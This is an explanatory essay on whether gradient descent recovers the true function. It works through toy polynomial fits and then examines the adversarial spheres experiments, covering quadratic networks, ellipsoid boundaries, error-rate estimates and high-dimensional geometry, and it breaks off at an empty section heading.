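# Does gradient descent favour the true function? The evidence from adversarial spheres

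## Implicit bias and what recovering the true function means

Implicit bias, in machine learning theory, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A large neural network can compute many different functions that fit any finite set of examples. These often include the rule that generated the examples, called the true function or the ground truth. Training might tend to find that rule, or it might tend to find another function that agrees with it on nearly every input anyone checks. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small artificial problem for studying this directly. The networks had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, so the true function is a threshold on a point's distance from the centre.

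### Classifiers, losses and optimizers

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, such as from the pixels of a photograph to "bird" or "bicycle". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier's true risk as the probability that it misclassifies a new random example, and its empirical error as the share of the training examples it gets wrong. The goal is low true risk, but a training algorithm can calculate only the empirical error. In a neural network, the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) fixes a family of functions, and the parameters (the numbers attached to the connections) select one function from that family.

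Training also needs a measure of badness that changes smoothly with the parameters, because a count of mistakes stays flat until some label flips. This measure is the loss. Where the answers are numbers, squared error is a common choice. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the correct label gets probability 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.105; at 0.99 it is about 0.010. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives the form for two labels, y = −1 or y = +1, and a network output N(x):

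loss = log(1 + e^(−y·N(x)))

This is positive however large y·N(x) becomes, so training can keep lowering the loss after every answer is right, by making the right answers more confident.

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters, usually random ones, and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step is θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(θ_{t−1}), where θ is the list of parameters, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates those slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, a popular variant, keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and squared slope, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. Sign gradient descent, a simpler relative of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope. The Vector Institute's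 *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* describes it as Adam without the memory. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

One can also take the slope of the loss with respect to the input and nudge the input in the direction that raises the loss. This is a standard way to make an adversarial example, which is an input chosen by search so that the model misclassifies it, usually close to an input that it classifies correctly. Image classifiers are notoriously vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues write that most images a leading model of the time classified correctly were very close to a similar-looking image that it misclassified.

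### Why fitting the data settles so little

Take three points from the parabola y = x², namely (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and fit them with a polynomial of degree four or less:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + w₄x⁴

The model has five parameters, but the three points impose only three conditions. The point at zero forces w₀ = 0, and the other two force w₂ + w₄ = 1 and w₁ + w₃ = 0. The parabola satisfies these conditions, so the architecture can compute the true function exactly. But x⁴ satisfies them too, and so does x² + 50x − 50x³, which reaches 19 at x = 0.5, where the parabola is at 0.25. All three functions have zero squared error on these points.

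Large networks are in the same position, to a greater degree. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though the same networks generalized well when trained on the real labels. These architectures evidently have the capacity to learn nonsense, so limited capacity is not what prevents it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that once the training error is zero, the loss on the training data no longer distinguishes among the solutions. Something other than that loss must therefore determine which solution the network learns.

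### Optimizer, architecture and data

*Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) uses "implicit bias" to mean a tendency of the optimizer specifically. This tendency is known exactly for some simple models. Vardi reports that when the output is linear in the parameters and the loss is squared error, gradient flow ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. The polynomial above is linear in its w's, so the result applies. If every w starts at zero, the nearest solution has w₂ = w₄ = ½, and the learned function is (x² + x⁴)/2.

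The true function was available, but gradient descent ended at a different one because that function's parameters are closer to the origin. Whether either function was true played no part. Splitting the weight between two terms puts the parameters about 0.71 from the origin, while the parabola's parameters are at distance 1. If training had started at w₂ = 1 with the other weights at zero, it would have stayed on the parabola.

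The optimizer works on parameters, though, and how much a small change in parameters changes the function depends on the architecture. Suppose the last term becomes 0.1·v·x⁴, with v as the parameter that training adjusts. The model can still express exactly the same functions, but gradient descent from zero now ends at about 0.99x² + 0.01x⁴, which is nearly right, because a given amount of x⁴ now requires a much larger parameter. This changes the parameter-function map, which takes parameter settings to the functions they compute. In a real network, many settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises earlier work in which the probability that random parameters produce a given function varied by orders of magnitude, with simple functions much more likely.

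Changing only the optimizer changes the solution for the rescaled polynomial. Sign gradient descent moves v exactly as fast as w₂, so with the same starting point and data, it ends at about 0.91x² + 0.09x⁴ instead. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a similar finding for practical optimizers, that adaptive methods, which include Adam, can select different solutions from SGD even when they fit the training data well.

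Data matter more simply, by shrinking the set of candidates. If we add the point (2, 4) to the original problem, gradient descent from zero ends at 0.2x + 0.9x² − 0.2x³ + 0.1x⁴. At x = 3, this polynomial gives 11.4, compared with 45 for the fit to three points and a true value of 9. With a fifth point from the parabola, x² is the only polynomial of degree four or less that fits.

These influences are harder to separate in an actual network, since nearly everyone trains networks with some form of gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided it by repeatedly drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that classified every training example correctly. The optimizer therefore cannot explain what these networks get right on new examples. With sixteen training images of the digits 0 and 7 and a small convolutional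 network, the random networks averaged about 83% on test images, against 96.3% for SGD from a standard initialization. SGD from a cruder initialization reached only 83.6%, which is why an earlier study had concluded that the optimizer hardly mattered. Extra width improved the SGD networks and left the random ones mostly unaffected, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimizer. Extra depth hurt both kinds, which suggests that the architecture is responsible.

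Their method becomes impractically slow beyond a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and using a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many of the networks that fit the data reach each level of test accuracy. For their basic network on ten classes of handwritten digits, the typical network that fit 30 training images scored 28.5%, while gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The optimizer's contribution therefore seems to be largest when data are scarce, although its advantage did not shrink with every increase in data. For a deeper network on the same digits, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. Binary networks of this size also differ from those in ordinary use.

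Theory does not yet fully cover the networks used in practice. Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, which include the widely used ResNets, was not well understood. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) still deals with networks that compute only linear functions, extending results from gradient flow to gradient descent.

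### Four senses of recovery

The experiments with digits measure accuracy on test images. Nobody can write down the true function for handwritten digits, so we can't check directly whether a network has found it. We can check this for the parabola, and doing so shows that "recovering the true function" could mean at least four things. Suppose that inputs are distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, that an error of up to 0.1 is tolerable, and that training has produced (x² + x⁴)/2.

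In the most lenient sense, recovering the true function means having low average error. The learned curve meets this standard, since it differs from the parabola by 1/15 (about 0.07) on average. Most evidence that networks generalize well is evidence of low average error.

A stricter sense requires no error anywhere the data can fall. The learned curve fails this test because it is off by 0.125 near x = 0.71. An average can hide such a failure, and if the bad region is small enough, random testing will probably miss it too, so finding it takes a search. The spheres test this stricter sense. A misclassified point on either sphere is an on-distribution error, since the data distribution could have produced it. One of the networks had such points even though it made no errors in millions of random tests. A boundary that stays strictly between the two spheres passes, even if it is not itself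 a sphere.

Recovering the true function could also mean matching it on all inputs, including those the data don't cover. At x = 2, the parabola gives 4 and the learned curve gives 10. Polynomials are a relatively easy case, because two polynomials that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere. This isn't true of neural networks in general, and a network could follow the parabola closely from −1 to 1 and do almost anything outside that range.

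In the fourth and most demanding sense, recovering the true function means recovering the same internal computation. One program might multiply x by itself while another computes (x + 1)(x − 1) + 1, which always gives the same output through different steps. There is some evidence that the optimizer influences the internal computation too. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit dataset in sequence, using SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimizer that also takes account of how parameters interact. From identical starting parameters, Shampoo produced internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those of the other two. The Shampoo network also forgot less of the earlier tasks, so the networks had learned different functions, and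 the experiment does not show whether the optimizer changes the internal computation when the function stays the same.

These senses are easy to confuse. A network with excellent test accuracy has recovered the true function in the first sense, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether it has done so in the other three.

### Where the question comes from

Zack M. Davis posed the question in its present form in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an April 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about why adversarial examples exist. One explanation he considers is that they exploit patterns in the data that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can destroy. On this explanation, gradient descent is "too smart" because it found everything useful in the training data, but the data didn't specify what people wanted. But Davis cites the spheres as some evidence that gradient descent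 being "dumb" may play a role, alongside the odd geometry of high-dimensional space. He remarks that a person would not need a million points to notice that every one of them has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3. He does not take this as an indictment of neural networks, and he ends by leaning tentatively towards the view that better methods can remove most adversarial examples.

There are three views of the spheres result. The first is that geometry and error rates explain it. In a high-dimensional space, most data points can be close to a mistake even when the error rate is tiny, so the mistakes need not reflect any preference for a wrong function. A more optimistic view is that training favours simple functions, and often finds the true function because the true function is often simple. The third view is that training favours some other property, such as a small parameter norm or a wide margin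 between the classes, and finds the true function only when that function happens to have the favoured property.

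## The concentric spheres experiment

This section follows *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), a revised and retitled version of *Adversarial Spheres*. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to explain why accurate image classifiers are so vulnerable to adversarial examples. According to several existing explanations, the cause was a flaw in the architecture or the training. Another explanation was that adversarial examples lie "off the data manifold", meaning that the data distribution could never have produced them. Nobody can check this for photographs, because nobody has a formula for which images the world produces. But when the data lie on two concentric spheres, it can be checked by measuring a point's distance from their centre.

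### The data

In the main experiments, a point is a list of 500 numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Points on the inner sphere have length 1 and label 0, and points on the outer sphere have length R = 1.3 and label 1. Half the data comes from each sphere, and the labels contain no noise. To generate a point, Gilmer and colleagues drew 500 independent numbers from a bell curve and divided each by the list's length, which makes every direction equally likely. For the outer sphere, they then multiplied each number by 1.3. They chose 1.3 arbitrarily and did not explore in detail how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

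The rule is easy to write down, since it only adds up the squares of the coordinates and compares the total with a fixed number between 1 and 1.69. But a network receives only the coordinates, and a single coordinate carries very little information about the label, because its typical size is about 0.045 on the inner sphere and 0.058 on the outer one, and its size varies a lot on both.

Copying the labels of nearby examples doesn't work either, because no examples are nearby. Two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 of them, the closest pair was still 1.25 apart. A random point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.84 from another outer point but only 1.64 from an inner one, so a method that copied the label of the nearest training example would classify almost every point as inner, even with a million examples. A network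 that does well on fresh points must therefore have learned something that behaves like length.

### Searching a sphere for errors

Gilmer and colleagues' manifold attack starts from a random data point, takes a gradient step of size 0.01 that raises the loss, and rescales the point to its original length. It repeats the step and the rescaling up to 1,000 times. The rescaling keeps the point on its own sphere, so the correct label never changes, and any misclassified point the attack finds is an on-distribution error.

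"Adversarial Spheres" used the attack in two ways. To estimate the distance to the nearest error, it stopped at the first misclassified point. To find the worst errors, it ran the attack for all 1,000 steps, which could carry the point a long way round the sphere.

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check the point it found and confirm the error. An attack can also fail when errors exist, because gradient steps can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The search may therefore miss a closer error, so the distances it measures are upper limits on the distance to the nearest one.

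The search can also fail because of rounding. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, ran a simpler model on the same kind of data and found that the search can stall when the model is very confident. The output probability is then so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero, and the point never moves. They avoided this by climbing the model's raw score, which doesn't flatten out, instead of the probability. Without such a fix, a model with many errors could look perfectly robust.

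### The ReLU network

The first network was ordinary for its time. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both layers used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using the statistics of the current batch. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network with Adam on cross-entropy loss for a million steps, with 50 points per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training was online, so they used each of the 50 million points only once.

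They then tested it on 10 million fresh points from each sphere, and it made no errors. They describe its error rate as less than 1 in 10 million. (The conventional 95% bound from 20 million clean draws is slightly looser, at about 1.5 in 10 million.)

The attack nevertheless found errors on the spheres. From random starting points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18, which is a turn of about 10 degrees as seen from the centre. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a typical inner point was closer to a misclassified inner point than to any point of the other class. When the search could leave the sphere, it found errors about twice as close. Those errors are harder to interpret because the data don't determine the correct label between the spheres, but the errors on the sphere show that adversarial examples can come from the data distribution.

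Gilmer and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the centre, in which each sphere appears as a circle. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary closely followed the circle of radius 1.15, which is the maximum-margin boundary, midway between the classes. In a slice through a worst-case adversarial example, the boundary bulged so far outward that the network confidently labelled points of length greater than 2 as inner. In a slice spanned by two perpendicular adversarial directions, the network misclassified every point of the outer circle.

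The network had low average error, but it still misclassified some points where the data can fall. Someone who looked only at random slices would have missed these errors and concluded that training had found the sphere.

The phenomenon seems to need many dimensions. With two dimensions and only 100 training points, the same model made no errors on the data. Gilmer and colleagues also repeated the full training procedure at every multiple of 10 dimensions up to 100, and the attack found no errors below 100. They add that errors may still exist there. The threshold is uncertain, since Bekasov and Murray, citing an earlier version of the paper, put it at about 60 dimensions.

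The argument from the ReLU network also has a gap, because perhaps no setting of the network's parameters would have been free of errors. Its output is made of flat pieces, so it cannot reproduce a sphere exactly, and Gilmer and colleagues do not prove that a network of this size can keep its boundary between the two spheres everywhere. Testing whether training favours the true function requires an architecture that is known to be able to represent that function.

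### Why the quadratic network draws an ellipsoid

The second network is much simpler. Each of its 1,000 hidden units takes a weighted sum of the 500 coordinates and squares it. The output adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w, and adds a negative number b:

l(x) = w·‖W₁x‖² + b

Here W₁ is the table of weights, with one row per hidden unit, and ‖W₁x‖² is the sum of the squared hidden values. The output l(x) is a logit. The network classifies x as "outer" if the logit is positive, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−l)) turns the logit into a probability. The network has 500,002 parameters.

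The architecture can represent the true function, and a perfect setting of its parameters is easy to write down. Each of the first 500 hidden units copies a different coordinate, and the other 500 have weights of zero, so the sum of squares is ‖x‖². With w = 1 and b = −1.3225, the logit is ‖x‖² − 1.3225, which changes sign at length 1.15, midway between the spheres.

Other settings of W₁ give other boundaries, and a standard piece of linear algebra shows exactly which ones are possible. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, W₁ = UΣVᵀ. This expresses the effect of W₁ as a rotation Vᵀ, followed by a stretch Σ that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor s_i, followed by another rotation U. (Either "rotation" may include a reflection, which makes no difference here.)

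Write z = Vᵀx for the rotated input. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so z lies on the same sphere as x, and if x is uniformly distributed over that sphere, so is z. The stretch turns each z_i into s_i·z_i. The last rotation, U, leaves the length of the result alone, so it disappears once we take the sum of squares:

‖W₁x‖² = ‖UΣz‖² = ‖Σz‖² = s₁²z₁² + s₂²z₂² + … + s₅₀₀²z₅₀₀²

The boundary is where the logit equals zero, that is, where w·Σs_i²z_i² + b = 0 (with Σ now meaning a sum over the 500 axes). Dividing by −b, which is positive, gives

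Σα_i z_i² = 1, where α_i = w·s_i²/(−b)

When all the α_i are positive, this is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. It extends a distance of 1/√α_i along axis i, so a large axis coefficient makes the ellipsoid short in that direction. Half a million parameters determine the boundary, but 500 axis coefficients and a rotation are enough to describe it. The rotation doesn't matter because the spheres look the same from every direction.

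The coefficients α_i determine whether the network makes any errors. On the inner sphere the z_i² add up to 1, so Σα_i z_i² is a weighted average of the α_i. Its largest value is the largest α_i, reached where that axis meets the sphere. The network classifies a point as inner when the sum is below 1, so it makes errors on the inner sphere exactly when some α_i is above 1. On the outer sphere the z_i² add up to R², so the smallest value of the sum is R² times the smallest α_i. The network therefore makes errors there exactly when some α_i is below 1/R². It is perfect if and only if every α_i lies in [1/R², 1], which is about [0.592, 1]. This means the ellipsoid must extend between 1 and 1.3 from the centre along every axis.

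A two-dimensional case shows how a network can classify a point correctly despite a wrong coefficient. Suppose α₁ = 1.1 and α₂ = 0.7. The inner point (1, 0) gives a sum of 1.1, and the network misclassifies it. The inner point halfway between the two axes gives 0.9, and the network classifies it correctly because the second coefficient makes up for the first. With 500 axes, the sum for a random point combines hundreds of coefficients, so the error rate can be very low even when most coefficients are wrong.

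The axis coefficients don't measure the network's confidence. With the perfect setting above, w = 1 and b = −1.3225, the network gives inner points a 0.42 probability of being outer and outer points a 0.59 probability, so it classifies every point correctly but with low confidence. Multiplying both w and b by 20 leaves every α_i unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.0016 and 0.9994. Cross-entropy loss is much lower for the second setting, though the two decision boundaries are identical.

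### Fresh data and a fixed million

Gilmer and colleagues first trained the quadratic network online, with the same setup as the ReLU network. The quadratic network reached a perfect solution, with all 500 axis coefficients in the allowed interval. The condition on the α_i covers every point of both spheres, so the network had no on-distribution errors, which is a much stronger result than a failed attack. Its boundary was not necessarily a sphere.

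They then limited the training set to a million examples. If the number of steps stayed the same, each example appeared about 50 times. The resulting network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but this time most of its axis coefficients were wrong.

The paper is inconsistent about how many coefficients were wrong. In the main text, Gilmer and colleagues report that 325 of the 500 coefficients lay outside the interval and that the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. In the caption of the figure that plots these coefficients, the numbers are 394 and 10⁻¹¹. A later passage about the same figure gives 80% wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, which fits the caption (394 of 500 is 79%) but not the main text (325 is 65%). The simplest explanation is that the paper mixes results from two trained networks, though Gilmer and colleagues don't mention a second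 one.

The two error rates differ by a factor of a billion, but this doesn't change the finding. With either set of numbers, well over half the axes were wrong, and random testing could not have revealed it. Even at an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, the expected number of mistakes is one in every 100 billion points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated both rates from the axis coefficients with a bell-curve approximation, which they chose for its simplicity and did not intend to be exact.

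The same architecture, trained with the same loss and optimizer, reached a perfect solution in one run and a badly warped ellipsoid in the other. The stated difference was the supply of data, and the third run helps determine how much of the warping that explains.

### Training from a perfect start

In the third run, Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution. Every axis coefficient was correct, and the network gave inner points a 0.0016 probability of being outer and outer points a 0.9994 probability. Both probabilities match the scaled-up example above to every reported digit, so the starting boundary was very probably the sphere of radius 1.15, the maximum-margin solution.

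The model had no mistakes left to correct, but those two probabilities still imply an average loss of about 0.0011 per example, so training continued to adjust the model to reduce it. The average loss on test data kept falling, while the worst-case loss, measured at the worst points the attack could find, rose rapidly. The number of wrong axis coefficients grew at a similar rate, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors on the spheres again. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because average cross-entropy loss does not directly measure whether answers are right.

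This may be the most informative run on whether gradient descent favours the true function, because it started at a perfect solution and training moved away from it. The first two runs started at random, so a bad result there could mean that training never came across a perfect solution.

Gilmer and colleagues don't specify whether this run used fresh data or the fixed million examples. They describe it only as the "above setup" with a new starting point. It probably used the fixed set, since the description comes straight after the million-example run, but the online run is also described just above. Either way, the first errors can't be a result of seeing the same points over and over. At 50 points per step, 1,000 steps use 50,000 points, a twentieth of the million, so training would hardly have begun to repeat examples by then.

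However, 1,000 steps is only a thousandth of the length of the online run that ended at a perfect solution. A network can leave the set of perfect solutions early and return later. If this run used the fixed training set of a million points, there is also no result for a perfect start followed by a million steps on fresh data.

### An independent run with a simpler model

Bekasov and Murray used logistic regression on the squares of the coordinates, which amounts to a quadratic network without the rotation. The model has one weight per coordinate, and its boundary is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes. They also worked in 500 dimensions, but most of their experiments used only 1,000 training points. They fitted the weights with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its slope.

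With a small training set, the model classified all 100,000 validation points correctly, yet the attack found points on the spheres that the model misclassified with more than 99% confidence. The attack no longer worked when Bekasov and Murray used a large training set. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help with the small set. They point out that the penalty discourages the large weights the model needs to separate the spheres with high confidence.

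Bekasov and Murray also tested whether the errors were specific to one trained model. They trained 1,000 models on random resamplings of the same 1,000 points and averaged their predictions. At the worst point the attack could find, this ensemble still gave the wrong answer a probability of 96.1%. They then trained a second such ensemble and tested it on the points that the first had misclassified, and it was wrong with a probability of 95.7%. They conclude that the attack exploited the training method rather than a particular ensemble. But both ensembles were trained on resamplings of the same 1,000 points, so some of the agreement may come from the data.

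For comparison, they drew 1,000 sets of weights at random, in proportion to how plausible each set was given the same training points and a broad initial assumption about the weights. At its worst, the average of these sets' predictions gave the wrong answer a probability of 55.8%, and a second random draw gave it only 20.5% at the same points. Many boundaries compatible with the 1,000 examples therefore differ from one another where the trained models were confidently and consistently wrong.

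## The view that geometry and error rates explain the result

Gilmer and colleagues explained their results without assuming that training prefers wrong functions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can be wrong in many directions and still almost never make a mistake, and its few mistakes lie close to nearly every data point. Both facts hold however the classifier was produced. On this view, the warped ellipsoid from the million-example run is roughly what we should expect from a very accurate but imperfect network.

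### From axis coefficients to an error rate

The quadratic network is the easiest place to check the claim about directions, because its axis coefficients α_i fix its error rate. The network misclassifies an inner point when Σα_i z_i² > 1, where z is the point in the rotated coordinates. To estimate how often this happens, Gilmer and colleagues use the recipe that generates the data and write z_i = u_i/‖u‖, where the u_i are n independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying both sides of the condition by ‖u‖², which equals Σu_i², gives Σα_i u_i² > Σu_i², or

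Σ(α_i − 1)u_i² > 0

The left side is now a sum of independent terms. Each u_i² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean m and variance v:

m = Σ(α_i − 1)

v = 2Σ(α_i − 1)²

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve, so

error rate on the inner sphere ≈ Φ(m/√v)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below t. For an accurate network, m is many standard deviations below zero. The outer sphere works the same way, with R²α_i in place of α_i and an error whenever the sum falls below zero.

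This derivation comes from the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text is missing a square root and a minus sign, and would give an error rate of 69% for the example below.

The estimate depends only on the average and spread of the coefficients. If the average is near 0.796, the middle of the allowed interval, and the spread is moderate, the network will be extremely accurate regardless of how many individual coefficients are correct.

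### A network that is wrong along every axis

In 500 dimensions, a network could have half its coefficients at 0.396 and half at 1.196, each 0.196 outside the allowed interval. Along half the axes its boundary is 1.59 from the centre, beyond the outer sphere, and along the other half it is 0.91 from the centre, inside the inner sphere. The network is therefore wrong along every axis, but its average coefficient is 0.796, which is within the allowed interval.

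On the inner sphere, m is −102 and √v is about 14.2, so the mean is 7.2 standard deviations below zero. The estimated error rate is about 3×10⁻¹³, and it is nearly the same on the outer sphere.

With only two distinct coefficients, we can also calculate the error rate exactly. Let t be the share of a point's squared length that lies along the 250 axes with coefficient 1.196. The network misclassifies an inner point only if the sum, 0.396(1 − t) + 1.196t, exceeds 1, which requires t above 0.755. It misclassifies an outer point only if t is below about 0.245. A random point has t close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so an error requires a deviation of about eight standard deviations. The exact distribution of t, derived from a ratio of sums of squared normally distributed numbers, gives an error rate of about 2×10⁻¹⁸ on each sphere. At a billion random points per second, finding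 the first mistake would take about 15 years on average.

The exact rate is more than 100,000 times lower than the estimate. The estimate can also be far too low, for example when a few coefficients are very large. Gilmer and colleagues found that the estimate closely matched the measured error rate whenever errors were frequent enough to measure. They also looked for a guaranteed upper limit, but could only prove limits that were too weak to be useful.

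This kind of compensation needs many dimensions. With one axis of each kind, the same two coefficients would misclassify 33% of inner points. With 50 of each, the rate is about 1 in 18,000, so a long training run would still include many misclassified points. That fits the attack's failure to find errors in about 60 dimensions or fewer, although that experiment used ReLU networks rather than quadratic ones.

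This is because a random point has very little of its squared length along any single axis. The average share is 1/500, and even the largest among a million random points is only about 5%. Suppose that 499 coefficients equal 0.796 and one is too large. That one would have to reach about 5, five times the permitted maximum, before we should expect the network to misclassify even one of a million inner points. A coefficient that is too small is even less likely to cause an error. Even if it were zero, the network would misclassify an outer point only if more than a quarter of the point's squared length lay along that axis.

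The case is stronger because accurate ellipsoids vastly outnumber perfect ones. If we chose all 500 coefficients at random between 0.3 and 1.3, about 59% of them would be wrong, yet the estimated error rate on the inner sphere would typically be around 10⁻¹⁹. The chance that all 500 were correct would be about 1 in 10¹⁹⁴. Gradient descent does not choose coefficients this way, but a training method that stopped at any accurate ellipsoid would almost certainly stop at an imperfect one, even if it had no bias towards error.

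### Why rare errors are close to most points

The other half of the argument concerns the distance to the nearest error. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and let μ(E) be the fraction of the sphere that E covers. Let d(E) be the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point of E. Gilmer and colleagues asked how large d(E) can be for a given μ(E).

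Errors are as far as possible from the rest of the sphere when they form a single spherical cap, the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut, like the region around a pole on a globe. If we expand a set on the sphere to include everything within some fixed distance of it, a cap grows less than any other set of the same size. Scattering the same errors over many patches would bring them closer to more points. The claim about caps is an isoperimetric result, related to the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible boundary. Gilmer and colleagues take it from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.

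It remains to find how far away a cap is. Put the pole on the first axis, so that a point's first coordinate is its height above the equator. In n dimensions, heights roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n is 500. Almost the whole sphere is therefore near the equator, whichever pole we choose. A cap that contains a share μ(E) of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since a typical point has a height near zero, this is also roughly its distance from the cap:

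largest possible d(E) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same expression for the height of a cap, with a correction that vanishes as the dimension grows. Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with the distances from a million random points to actual caps, and it matched closely.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 2.33/22.4, or 0.104. With an error rate of 1 in 10 million, it gives 5.20/22.4, or 0.233. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even at the lower error rate, an average inner point is closer to a misclassified inner point than to the outer sphere. For that distance to reach 0.3, the error rate must be about 10⁻¹¹ or less, which is far too low to measure by random testing.

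The theorem holds for any set of errors on the sphere, regardless of how many layers the model has, which optimizer trained it, or whether it was trained at all. Finding that a model with a 1% error rate has errors close to most points therefore does not show a weakness specific to neural networks.

### Trained networks compared with the optimum

The theorem limits how far away errors can be, but a real network's errors could be much closer than that limit. Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with results from the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and a much larger ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and over 29 million parameters. They trained each architecture with five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate from 100,000 random points and the average distance to an error by running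 the manifold attack from 100 random points.

The networks came close to the optimum. Their errors were about as far from typical points as they would have been if all of each network's errors lay in one cap. A few networks appeared to exceed the theorem's bound, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to noise and to attacks that missed the nearest error. Architecture size made little difference.

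This is the best experimental evidence for the geometric view. If networks had some further defect that scattered errors among the data, their errors would be closer to the data than the optimal distance, and in this comparison they mostly weren't. The error rate is then enough to explain how close the errors are.

However, the comparison includes only networks with measurable error rates, and more accurate networks can fall well short of the optimum. For the ReLU network that made no errors on 10 million inner test points, the attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. If those errors had formed a single cap, the error rate would have been about 3 in 100,000, or roughly 300 errors in the test. The errors must therefore be more scattered than a cap. The network may be even further from the optimum, since the attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

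The network that is wrong along every axis has a similar gap. An average inner point is about 0.27 from one of the network's errors. If those errors formed a cap of the same tiny size, the distance would be about 0.38. So for very accurate networks, the error rate sets an upper limit on the distance, but the shape of the learned boundary also matters.

### Networks that ignore some of their inputs

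A network can be extremely accurate without even looking at all the coordinates. Gilmer and colleagues considered a model that adds up the squares of only the first k coordinates and compares the total with a threshold b:

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_k² = b

In high dimensions, the first k coordinates of a random point contain very nearly k/n of its squared length. The sum of their squares is therefore a good substitute for the full sum, as a large random sample is for a census.

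According to Gilmer and colleagues, such a model with 2,000 inputs can ignore 62% of them and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Their own formula gives about 2×10⁻¹⁰ for that case. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would require about 3,000 inputs with 62% ignored, or 2,000 inputs with about half ignored. The correction weakens the example only slightly, because an error rate of 2×10⁻¹⁰ is still too low for ordinary testing to reveal.

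A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions, so it is half the size needed to compute the length of a 2,000-dimensional input. After training such a network, Gilmer and colleagues still estimated its error rate at only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. They suggest that a network may need to be much larger to reach zero error than to reach very low error.

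Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, built a smaller version with spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0 in 100 dimensions. They trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units on 64 million fresh points, and its error rate on 100,000 test points was below 1 in 10,000. But the network could not respond to changes in at least ten directions, so they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along those directions alone without changing the network's output at all. The network ignored a large change that it should have detected, unlike in most adversarial examples, where a model reacts to a small change it should ignore.

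These undersized networks could not have represented the true function, so they are not evidence that training avoids it. But they show that a network can score almost perfectly without using half its inputs. An equally good score from a larger network is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to compute length.

### Where the remaining errors come from

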